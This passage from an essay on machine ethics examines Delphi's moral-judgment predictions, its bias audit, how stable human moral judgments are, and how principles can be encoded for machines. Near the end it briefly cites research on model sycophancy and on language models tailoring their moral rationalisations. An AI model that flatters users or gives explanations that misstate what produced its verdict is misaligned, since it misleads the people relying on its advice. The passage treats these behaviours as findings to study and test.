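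To further test how Delphi handles context, the team wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple action. One series starts with ignoring a phone call, then adds details such as the call coming from a friend during working hours or from parents who abandoned you. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1% higher than that of GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. When a detail changed, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount. These results are better evidence of generalisation than the main score, but the set is small and the researchers wrote it themselves.

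The Norm Bank comparisons with general language models are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with a few in its prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training and alignment do not fully equip a model to predict moral judgments. But Delphi was trained on more than a million examples in the Norm Bank's format, and only a few examples raised GPT-3's score by 22.6 points. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and Delphi may therefore reflect GPT-4's unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme.

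### How recent language models compare

Models from 2025 often agree with majority moral verdicts without being trained on a special moral dataset. Machidon and colleagues gave 500 items from ETHICS to new annotators and to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. These scores are not comparable to Delphi's 92.8% because the tests differ. ETHICS has also been public for years, so its scenarios may have been in the models' training data, although the annotators' labels were new.

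Human agreement is a better benchmark. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. With three people choosing between two answers, that implies that each agreed with the majority on about 94% of items, though the majority included their own vote. The models are close to the typical annotator on this test, but probably not better. The models did worse on questions about fair treatment, where Claude scored 82%.

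The annotators and models also picked the moral principles behind many of their verdicts from a list that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues found that models often gave the same verdict as people for different stated reasons. They measured the overlap in reasons by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number at least one of them chose. On everyday moral cases, the average was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. The leading models resembled one another more closely, at 0.69. So most of the mismatch in reasons also exists among people, and the models stand out chiefly for how similar their reasons are to one another's. The reasons matter for reflective equilibrium because two judges who agree on a verdict but accept different principles may disagree about the next case.

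Larger models tend to match people's moral judgments more closely on at least one kind of question. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The distance *D* between a model's preferences and people's fell with model size *S* roughly as *D* ∝ *S*^−0.10. By that formula, making a model ten times as large reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people's preferences, and this advantage was greater among small models.

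Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports the opposite trend. He used a survey based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to a few basic concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample, and the difference grew as models became more capable. The two findings are compatible, because a model may agree with most people about whom to sacrifice in a crash and still rank loyalty or authority quite differently. Accuracy on one set of cases is therefore weak evidence about a model's whole moral outlook.

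### Asking the same person twice

All these scores assume that a person has one answer for a model to predict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. The 288 people in the analysis, nearly all British, rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should make the sacrifice. Six to eight days later they rated the same cases again, with only the characters' names changed. About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate of reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, similar to correlations found with other moral questionnaires, so the ratings probably didn't change just because these dilemmas are strange.

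Kidney allocation is closer to a decision that an AI system might help with. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a different order each time. The larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, measured stability as how often a person gave their own most frequent answer. Stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for three controversial ones. Someone who is 86% stable will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time.

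Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of this instability. On the controversial pairs, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones. Their answers were also less stable when a statistical model estimated that the two patients had similar overall priority by the respondent's own standards.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people did so for 73.4%. The same-person figure was 88.6% for a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule perfectly, so fitting error explains about half of the disagreement between one person's sessions. The rest suggests that people weighed the patients somewhat differently from day to day.

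*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study with 404 participants, confirmed the pattern. Over three to five sessions, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as time passed after training.

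This inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If a person gives her usual answer to a question 86% of the time and the exceptions are unpredictable, no model can predict her individual answers to it with more than 86% accuracy. Majority labels average out some of this noise, but Delphi's 92.8% accuracy is still hard to interpret without knowing how often the Norm Bank's contributors would give the same answer again.

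Some changes of answer are improvements, however. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, four participants changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient mattered while reasoning about it. Two of them reconsidered the importance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Reflective equilibrium requires this kind of revision, but researchers cannot distinguish it from fatigue if a survey records only choices. In the 2025 experiment, for example, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they cared about.

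### Does holding a judgment make it credible?

Instability is one reason to distrust moral judgments. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and often nothing shows which to trust. But even a perfectly stable judgment may be wrong. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's belief in a moral claim corresponds to the claim's credibility. If the starting judgments have no credibility, making them coherent may not give them any.

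Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened the objection in 2010 with an extreme example. Someone could be calm, informed and disinterested and still judge that killing at random is morally required. The usual conditions for a considered judgment restrict only how a person arrives at it, not its content, so this judgment would qualify. An obvious remedy is to admit only judgments that are already justified.

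Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject filtering out bad judgments at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that any such filter needs standards for what is justified, and those standards could conflict with the theories a person would accept after full reflection. They think it is better to let the bad judgments in and remove them once all the relevant arguments are available. On this view, the result is credible because of the process of reflection that produced it. Someone firmly committed to random killing might keep that commitment to the end, but they argue that this no more discredits the method than a creationist going through the motions of science discredits science.

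The reply alone does little to defend Delphi, because Delphi has no such process. Its training never compares a judgment with a principle or an argument. A lone contributor who favoured random killing would have almost no effect among a million other examples, but the same would be true of an early abolitionist in a slaveholding society. Jiang and colleagues' own audit found that Delphi had absorbed some common prejudices.

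Developers who want to rely on such a model's verdicts therefore have to do some filtering in advance, by the method that the defenders reject. The Delphi team had already begun to do so by including Social Bias Frames to counter prejudice and later training a revised model, Delphi+, on extra judgments about topics they had selected. Both steps are sensible, but they rest on moral views about which judgments need correcting.

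The reply is stronger if the model is only the first stage of a larger system that later revises its judgments. Then it would be a mistake to require every training example to be credible at the start. But the later stages would need more information than a bare label provides, so it would help to keep each annotator's separate answer, their confidence, their reasons, and their answer when asked again. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar view from the kidney data. They call for methods that ask people to explain their choices, because the choices alone did not show why preferences had changed.

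## Testing where a purely descriptive model falls short

Delphi's 92.8% accuracy tells us how well it predicts the judgments of people like those who supplied its training data. A model can do well on that test and still fall short in four ways:

- It may copy errors that most contributors share, such as a prejudice against poor people.
- It may give conflicting verdicts on questions that differ only in wording.
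- It may give verdicts without reasons, so nobody can tell which features of a case produced them.
- It predicts what people think, which may not be what is right.

A shared error is a mistake that contributors could recognise by a standard they already accept. For example, someone who believes in equal rights makes such a mistake if they think a homeless person has fewer rights. Correcting all such mistakes would not close the gap between what people think and what is right, because a whole society can accept the wrong standards.

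### Errors that the contributors share

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Of these, 900 are correct and 100 express a prejudice that the contributors have in common. Three models take the test:

| Model | Agreement with the labels | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 90% |
| Corrects the prejudice and copies the rest | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the prejudice and gets 50 other cases wrong | 95% | 85% |

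The best model ranks last on held-out accuracy. The second model loses ten points for removing the prejudice and ranks below a model that keeps the prejudice and makes 50 more mistakes. In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a model that is always right has an accuracy of 1 − *e*.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If three annotators each err independently on 10% of cases, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all the annotators share a prejudice, their majority is wrong wherever the prejudice applies, however many annotators there are.

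Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, discuss a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions can't be settled by measurement as an ox's weight can. They cite hostility towards Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. The contrast has force even if moral questions have correct answers, because averaging does not remove a shared prejudice the way it cancels out wrong guesses about an ox.

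### The human-rights audit

To find shared errors, a tester needs a standard that does not come from the labels. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 sentence templates, such as one saying that a group has the right to equal pay, and filled each with 213 social and demographic identities. This produced 8,094 statements, and they counted each one that Delphi rejected as a failure.

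Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rates varied widely between groups:

| Type of identity | Failure rate | Examples of identities affected |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | Poor, homeless, lower-class and wealthy people |
| Continent or region of origin | 2.96% | People from the Middle East, Africa and Central America |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | People from North Korea, Iran and China |
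| Politics | 1.05% | Libertarians, Republicans |
| Nationality | 0.97% | Non-American, foreign and Cuban people |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | Black people, Native Americans |
| Disability | 0.39% | Non-disabled people, people of short stature |
| Religion | 0.22% | Protestants |
| Appearance | 0.20% | Beautiful people |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0% | None |

Some of the low rates may come from only one or two failed statements. For example, thirteen identities would yield 494 statements, so a single failure would give a rate of 0.20%. The list surprisingly includes wealthy and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention privilege except to draw attention to it, which may have affected what Delphi learned about such words.

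The team then repeated the audit with "should have the right" in place of "have the right". The failure rate fell to 0.2%, about 15 statements. The rate for socio-economic status fell from 6.07% to 1.21%, and the rate for continent of origin fell to zero. Some failures remained for homeless people and people from North Korea.

This drop matters because "have the right" can be read as a report of fact. Someone might say that people from North Korea lack a certain right because their government does not respect it, while believing that they ought to have it. If most people read the sentence that way, an accurate descriptive model should reject it. Jiang and colleagues accept that the plain wording inclines Delphi to describe the world as it is, and they take the lower rate as a sign that Delphi has also learned people's aspirations. Yet they count every failure in both versions as bias. In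 a footnote to the preprint, they add that some failures may come from misunderstood language, which they could not easily separate from prejudice. The 1.3% figure therefore probably overstates how often prejudice caused Delphi to reject these statements.

In other respects the audit is too easy. The right answer is always to agree, so a program that agreed with everything would score perfectly. A fairer test would include rights that nobody has, such as a right to steal from one's neighbours. People can also endorse equal rights in the abstract and still judge particular situations with prejudice. Users of Delphi's public demo found errors on queries such as "black people walking towards you at night", a kind of prompt the audit does not contain.

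In the audit, Jiang and colleagues also rely on a moral principle, that every group should have every right in the Declaration, so they count any disagreement by the model as evidence of bias. Few readers will object to the principle, but it does not come from the Norm Bank. The team needed a top-down standard to find a bottom-up model's faults, well before they used one to correct any of them.

### Missing knowledge and strange combinations

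Some of Delphi's errors reflect missing information about local customs more than prejudice. Delphi returns "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, which fits local custom in both places. But it also returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive. The American contributors may have described their own customs accurately. Judgments from people in India and Sri Lanka would help more than a principle of respect for local customs, which would not correct this answer without information about the custom itself.

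Other errors come from combinations that people rarely discuss. Jiang and colleagues note that Delphi can make mistakes people hardly ever make on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs." Delphi can make these mistakes even if no contributor approves of genocide. The Norm Bank contains few trade-offs between a terrible act and a public benefit, but many ordinary cases in which a good purpose excuses an act, such as killing a bear to save a child. Delphi probably extends this pattern too far because nothing in its training requires it to weigh the harm against the benefit.

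Held-out accuracy is a poor measure of how a model handles such queries because the test set resembles the training set and so rarely includes them. People who try to break a system soon find them. The public demo received more than four million queries, so even one absurd answer per 10,000 queries would have produced more than 400.

### Conflicting verdicts

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested what general principles Delphi had learned. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks, then tested Delphi on short moral stories. Because Delphi is sensitive to phrasing, they wrote ten versions of many items and combined the scores.

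Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal freedom than to community or religious purity, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty or authority. They agreed with every statement that the welfare of all people counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues compare these answers to the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group that probably resembles the people who supplied the labels. The researchers had no record of the labellers' politics and inferred them from other research on crowdworkers.

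This outlook contained contradictions. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong, though one of the two must be true. Averaging across versions of an item makes the final score steadier but can hide this problem. A score of 5 out of 10 may mean that Delphi was neutral about every version, or that it agreed with half and disagreed with the other half.

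Other examples that Fraser and colleagues call inconsistent are less clear. Delphi's answers fully supported the idea that following scripture can never be wrong, but gave the same idea about religious tradition only 3.5 out of 10. But many believers would follow a sacred text and distrust later customs. Delphi also agreed that people should be loyal to family members who have done wrong, and that opposing a family's beliefs may be right, but a daughter can be loyal to her parents and still disagree with them. A tester needs some further principle to show that these answers conflict, and the contributors may not accept it.

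The trolley cases raise a similar difficulty. Delphi returned "it's ok" for diverting the trolley with a switch, but "it's not ok" for pushing the man off the footbridge. It also rejected the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. Approving the switch conflicts with Delphi's blanket rejection of harm for a greater good on the questionnaire. But many people make the same distinction between the two cases, so a descriptive model succeeds by reproducing it. Reflective equilibrium also requires asking whether the distinction is defensible, which cannot be determined from the labels.

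Delphi's treatment of inaction is also hard to interpret. It judged torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds negatively. It labeled not torturing the person "discretionary", with the comment "it's expected". If the torture is wrong, refraining is a duty, so the label conflicts with the first verdict, although the comment does not. Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi's answers reflect a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. But most of their scenarios about not acting received the middle score, including some unrelated to torture, so Delphi may just handle negative phrasing poorly.

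People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues hold a model to a higher standard because, they argue, an algorithm works more like a policy than like a person. An official may be excused for deciding two similar cases differently, but a rule that thousands of people depend on should not give different results when the same question is worded differently.

Wording effects also create a problem for any later attempt at reflective equilibrium. The formal model begins with a set of commitments. If a system accepts a claim in one wording and rejects it in another, developers cannot tell which answer belongs in the set. They could ask each question several ways and keep only the stable answers, or weight each commitment by its stability. Otherwise they may use a principle to correct a commitment that came only from how the question was phrased.

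### Verdicts without reasons

Talat and colleagues show that Delphi's short comments can leave out the kind of reason behind a judgment. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking it while pregnant. The first reason is presumably medical, the second is religious, and the third is a health risk on which doctors disagree. The output shows none of this, and a person who ignored the advice would be making a different kind of mistake in each case, if any.

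Fraser and colleagues tested for a related problem by giving Delphi 16 stories about odd but harmless conduct. In an earlier study, 330 people aged 18 to 40 had rated such conduct at about 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi gave 11 of the 16 a negative verdict, including one about a man who covers his chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. It also condemned the conduct in all five stories that psychologists had written about disgusting but harmless acts. In one, a family eats its own dog after a car has killed it. Fraser and colleagues had expected more lenient verdicts because Delphi's answers generally put freedom and harm first.

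The Delphi team chose to include manners, which explains why the data contains such judgments but not why the model treats ketchup as worse than people do. The ketchup result is a failure by descriptive standards because the aim was to predict what people think. It also shows a problem with leaving out reasons. "Wrong because it hurts someone" and "wrong because it looks revolting" lead to different verdicts on the next case, and the model can't tell them apart from a negative label alone.

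Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that nobody can inspect what a machine has learned from examples, so nobody can determine how it will act in new situations. That is a strong reason to test such a machine widely and to add principles that people can read. His further argument, which is weaker, appeals to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Passamonti infers that a machine could fail to reach a moral decision and so cannot be a moral agent. But the proof does not show that any particular program runs forever. Delphi performs a limited number of steps and always returns an answer. Its problem is that it does so even when it has no good basis for one. The designer of a more elaborate system could add a time limit and a safe default.

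### Does predicting a judgment amount to making one?

Jiang and colleagues' main defence against many of these criticisms is that Delphi only describes people's moral judgments. In the preprint, they note that some philosophers, including Rawls, have drawn prescriptive conclusions from a bottom-up method, but say that doing so requires further arguments. They also claim that the method is useful whatever morality turns out to be. If there are objective moral truths, refining and filtering common opinion may lead towards them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If morality is a human construct, the method still gives a representative picture of what people share. The comparison with science would be more persuasive if Delphi's training did any refining, as scientists do when they discard perceptions that conflict with good theories.

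Talat and colleagues reject the defence that such a model is purely descriptive. They argue that a moral judgment ranks possible states of the world as better or worse, so a system that generates moral judgments is prescribing, regardless of what its makers intended. They also see a conflict in the aim of collecting diverse opinions, because a survey of opinion should record disagreement, but a guide to conduct cannot give the same person contradictory instructions.

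Their conclusion is too strong as a claim about prediction in general. "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" describes an opinion that the reader is free to reject. Delphi outputs only "it's rude", without attributing the judgment to anyone. The objection therefore applies fully to the way Delphi presents its answers, but a designer could meet part of it by stating whose opinions the model predicts and how those opinions divide.

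A single verdict on abortion hides how much people disagree about it. According to Fraser and colleagues, an early version of Delphi returned "it's murder" for aborting a baby, and a later version returned "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most. The poll measured views on legality, not morality, but neither of Delphi's answers comes close to describing that division. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi on contested US political issues, treats the model as a useful sandbox for the wider problem of aligning language models with a diverse population.

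Fraser and colleagues point out that showing how opinion is divided would still not tell a machine what to do. If 70% of people approve of an action and 30% object, a designer who follows the majority needs a reason to think the majority should decide, and that reason is not in the data. Fraser and colleagues mention a survey about self-driving cars in which most respondents preferred hitting overweight people to hitting athletes. A responsible carmaker should not build this preference into its cars, even though an accurate model would predict it.

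The way Jiang and colleagues use Delphi also weakens their defence. In one experiment, a language model proposed five possible next sentences for a story. Delphi scored each for moral acceptability, and the program normally kept the one with the highest score. Human raters found the resulting stories kinder and fairer than those from other methods. This may be a good use of the model, but it is not a descriptive one, because a prediction of crowdworkers' opinions decides what happens in the story. Talat, Blix and colleagues identify a smaller slip of the same kind in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their critique. The first Delphi paper highlighted outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct, including advice against coffee in pregnancy. The outputs of a purely descriptive model should be judged only by whether the crowdworkers would agree with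 them.

Talat and colleagues' deepest objection is that a purely descriptive model leaves out the debate through which people work out their ethical views. Slavery once had wide support in the United States, and people came to reject it because some argued against the majority. A model trained on opinions from one period preserves them and gives nobody a chance to challenge them, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy". Such a model also obscures who is responsible. The crowdworkers cannot control what the system does with their answers, and the "common sense" that results may not be any one person's view. If a company put the model inside a larger automated system, someone harmed by a decision would struggle to find the moral assumption behind it, let alone contest it.

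The two sides are closer on several of these points than their tone suggests. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a snapshot of its training data and warn against using outdated opinions to shape the future. They say it is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday ethical decisions, and that society has to debate whether any successor should give moral advice. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common, so a model might learn some moral judgments that are widely shared. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disagreement makes the project hopeless, but wide agreement doesn't show that a judgment is correct, because people can also share an error.

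The main disagreement is over what to build. Talat and colleagues would rather reduce particular harms directly than train systems to pass moral judgment. They compare a safe machine to a car with seat belts, which protect people without any grasp of ethics. Jiang and colleagues answer that AI already screens job applicants and takes part in other morally loaded decisions, too quickly and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to be enough. Reducing particular harms directly suits systems with a narrow task, where engineers can list most of the harms in advance. A general chatbot receives requests that nobody anticipated, so its developers need some way to extend moral standards to new cases, which they can do without treating the average opinion as final.

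### Which shortfalls persist in recent language models

Wording effects have persisted in models since Delphi. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the tendency to favour one answer into four components: stance, position, word and verdict. The division is useful because a "no" can have several sources. A model might favour disagreeing with whoever is asking (stance), the option in a certain place on the list (position), the word "no" itself (word), or condemning the act (verdict). Only the last concerns morality, and each would need a different correction.

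Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm from an action as worse than equal harm from a failure to act, as when parents refuse a vaccine because a death from the vaccine seems worse to them than a death from the disease. A model that repeatedly answers "no" when asked whether someone should act could be biased towards omission or just towards the word "no".

Asking every question in two ways helps to separate these. Suppose a model answers "no" to 80% of questions of the form "Should she act?" and to 40% of questions of the form "Should she refrain from acting?" about the same dilemmas. Let *o* be its lean towards inaction and *n* its lean towards the word "no", both measured from an even split. If the two simply add up, then

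0.5 + *o* + *n* = 0.8 and 0.5 − *o* + *n* = 0.4,

which gives *o* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.1. The lean towards inaction is twice as large as the lean towards "no". The model also contradicts itself in at least 20% of the dilemmas, because it says "no" to both questions at least that often. A test with only one form of the question would reveal none of this.

Even a consistent preference for inaction is not necessarily a mistake. Some moral theories hold that killing is worse than letting die, and their supporters would not call the preference a bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) addresses this by looking for omission bias that stays the same across framings while allowing for philosophical disagreement. A tester who wants to stay neutral about the theories can at least check whether a model's preference for inaction changes with the wording, since no theory supports a preference that does.

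Studies cited in *OMIT the Action* suggest that the problem is serious. One found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions, and another that ChatGPT's moral advice is inconsistent but still influences its users' judgment. So the way a person happens to phrase a question may sway them towards one answer or its opposite. Results from one model may not hold for the next. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* cites research on 45 language models in which sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reversed between generations. Developers therefore need to repeat wording tests on each new model.

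Of these shortfalls, the lack of reasons has changed the most. Current models can explain a verdict at length, so the sister could ask whether her lie would still be acceptable if her brother had relied on it. This improves on "it's okay" because it gives people something to question. But a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. *OMIT the Action* cites evidence that language models tailor their moral rationalisations. A developer can test an explanation by changing the feature it mentions. If the explanation is that a lie is wrong because someone will rely on it, the verdict should change in a case where nobody will rely on it.

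Predicting human judgements more accurately does not remove the errors people share. The larger models that Takemoto found closer to human preferences are also closer to any prejudices in those preferences. A model that corrected the majority's mistake would score worse in Machidon and colleagues' comparison with a majority verdict, as in the invented example of 1,000 labels. Greater consistency does not help either, because a model that gives the same prejudiced verdict in every wording will pass every test of consistency.

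## Choosing principles and putting them in a form a machine can apply

To correct the errors that a model shares with its contributors, developers need principles from another source. Somebody has to choose them, and a program then has to apply words such as "kill" and "deceive" to descriptions that may not contain those words.

### Where the principles can come from

Delphi-Hybrid, the hybrid version of Delphi, uses a list of moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Gert wanted to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use but don't spell out. He starts from five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five of his rules forbid causing these harms directly, beginning with "do not kill". The other five concern conduct that causes them indirectly: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law and do your duty. Gert adds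 moral ideals, such as relieving pain and aiding the needy, which people do well to follow but may neglect without punishment.

Gert claims that the list fits everyday moral judgment, and he argues that all rational people would endorse such a system if they wanted agreement and relied only on beliefs that every rational person holds. When rules conflict, he asks people to establish the morally relevant facts and then compare what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. The sister at the party would have to ask whether praise would still be worth anything if everybody knew that people may lie about speeches. Gert accepts that fully informed, rational people can reach different answers, so his system does not always supply the single verdict that a program has to return.

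His description of common morality is also open to dispute. In a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) is surprised that Gert never mentions W. D. Ross, whom many philosophers credit with the most accurate account of common-sense morality. Ross included helping others in his list of *prima facie* duties, which are considerations that count for or against an act without settling the matter, whereas Gert makes it only an ideal. Stratton-Lake notes that most people think it wrong to refuse help when helping would be almost no burden. A program using Ross's list could classify that refusal as wrong, while one using Gert's would classify it as falling short of an ideal.

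The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Jiang and colleagues used to audit Delphi, has political support. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1948, so governments decided what it contains. Its rights can conflict, and it allows the law to limit them for the sake of other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare, but it gives no method for weighing these against one another. It also barely covers private conduct such as white lies. Even for the audit, Jiang and colleagues had to turn the articles into sentences about particular groups. A few of these sentences are negative, such as one stating that a group is held in slavery, so a program that agreed with every sentence would not get a perfect score.

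A single moral theory can settle far more conflicts. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes JEREMY, a program that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone affected. Suppose the sister's lie would give her brother 6 units of pleasure and give her 1 unit of displeasure from guilt, while the truth would give him 4 units of displeasure now but spare him 2 later. The lie scores 5 and the truth scores −2, so under this theory she should lie. Only a tie could leave such a program undecided, but someone has to supply the numbers. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and concluded that designers must first define the good that a principle aims at. They also found that many papers refer to "deontology"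 or "consequentialism" without specifying a version, and these terms alone are too vague to program.

Critics objected that JEREMY's theory conflicts with many people's intuitions, so its makers built a second program, W.D., which follows Ross's several duties. W.D. uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. The duties come from Ross, but the program learns how to balance them from someone's verdicts on cases.

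Developers can also ask the public for principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to write a constitution, a document of principles for training or guiding a language model. About 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements with enough agreement within the opinion groups they had identified, then reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X". The resulting principles have some claim to popular consent, though the organisers chose the agreement threshold and the final wording.

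The participants' proposals included a statement that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another that nobody should train AI on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). A vote can measure which statement is more popular, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when both pass. American courts sometimes give no effect to either of two contradictory provisions. He and colleagues suggest that developers could use a similar rule to flag contradictory proposals. If developers applied this rule strictly, though, the model would have no guidance on the subjects that divide people most.

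### When a principle adds support of its own

Suppose developers search the Norm Bank and find that contributors approve of most lies that spare someone's feelings. They adopt the principle that such lies are acceptable, and it matches 95% of the relevant labels. Delphi learned from the same labels, and its outputs also match the principle 95% of the time. These two results are only one piece of evidence for the principle, because both depend on the contributors' judgments. If the contributors were wrong about these lies, the principle and the model would both be wrong, and they would still match.

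Daniels's requirement of independent support, known as the independence constraint, rules out this double counting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, no judgment may support both a principle and the background theories behind it. To meet the constraint, the developers would need some other reason to accept kind lies. For example, they could use psychological research on whether people who are told such lies are later glad of them.

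D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some judgments so they can present them later as independent support. Carl Knight replied that this would not work, because a judgment that supports the principle does so whether or not anyone held it back. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back data for a more limited purpose. If a principle also fits labels that the developers set aside, it probably does not depend on quirks of the examples they used to find it. But the same contributors supplied those labels, so the fit is not evidence that the contributors are right.

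DePaul's alternative was to expose accidental generalizations with a larger sample of cases. Suppose that in every example of a harmful lie, someone also relied on what the liar said. "Lies are wrong when they cause harm" and "lies are wrong when someone relies on them" then fit the examples equally well. A new case can distinguish them: someone buys a car relying on a lie about its brakes, but sells it before driving it. If contributors still condemn the lie, the principle about harm doesn't explain their judgment.

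This works only if the cases vary in the right ways, and even the Norm Bank has few in which a terrible act would produce a public benefit. Adding cases also can't reveal a prejudice that contributors bring to all of them. If people give less weight to homeless people's claims in disputes about housing, they may do the same in disputes about medical care, and then a principle that discounts those claims will keep passing the test. DePaul's method therefore catches accidental patterns, but correcting a shared error requires support from something other than the contributors' judgments about cases.

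By this standard, Gert's rules gain little support from agreeing with the Norm Bank, since he meant them to describe ordinary judgment. His argument about rational people gives them more independent support, for those who accept it. Principles proposed by American adults come from much the same population as the Norm Bank's labels. Utilitarians have arguments that don't depend on matching people's verdicts, which helps explain why their theory conflicts with so many of them. The Declaration has a separate origin, but many contributors have probably grown up with its ideas, so it isn't wholly independent of their judgments. To correct anything, a constraint has to disagree with some of the labels, and the developers need a reason to side with it when it does.

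### From "do not kill" to a count of words

Delphi-Hybrid has to determine whether "do not kill" applies to phrases that don't contain the word "kill", such as "shooting a bear to save your child". It begins with COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million items of commonsense knowledge. Given an event *e* and a type of relation *r*, such as what the person wanted or what happened next, COMET generates the continuations *c* with the highest probability *p*(*c* | *e*, *r*). Jiang and colleagues use eleven relations and keep five continuations for each, giving 55 short inferences per event. For the bear example, these include that the person "kills a bear", needed "to have a gun" and looks "brave".

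Next the program searches the inferences for morally salient terms, words that the team had associated with each of Gert's principles. It counts the matches and stores the totals in what the team call a moral saliency vector. In a simplified form, if *T*ₖ is the list of terms for principle *k*, then

*v*ₖ(*e*) = number of times a term from *T*ₖ appears in the inferences about *e*.

Symbolic rules then turn the counts into verdicts. One rule returns "neutral" when an event suggests "protect consciousness" more strongly than "do not kill", because the killing may be justified as a way of saving lives. For example, if the inferences about the bear contained six terms for protection and four for killing, this rule would return "neutral". A later step combines the results with Delphi's own predictions.

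This design has real advantages. The same inferences always produce the same verdict, and a developer can look up which words produced it and change the rule. But a good deal of what "do not kill" means is missing from the counts:

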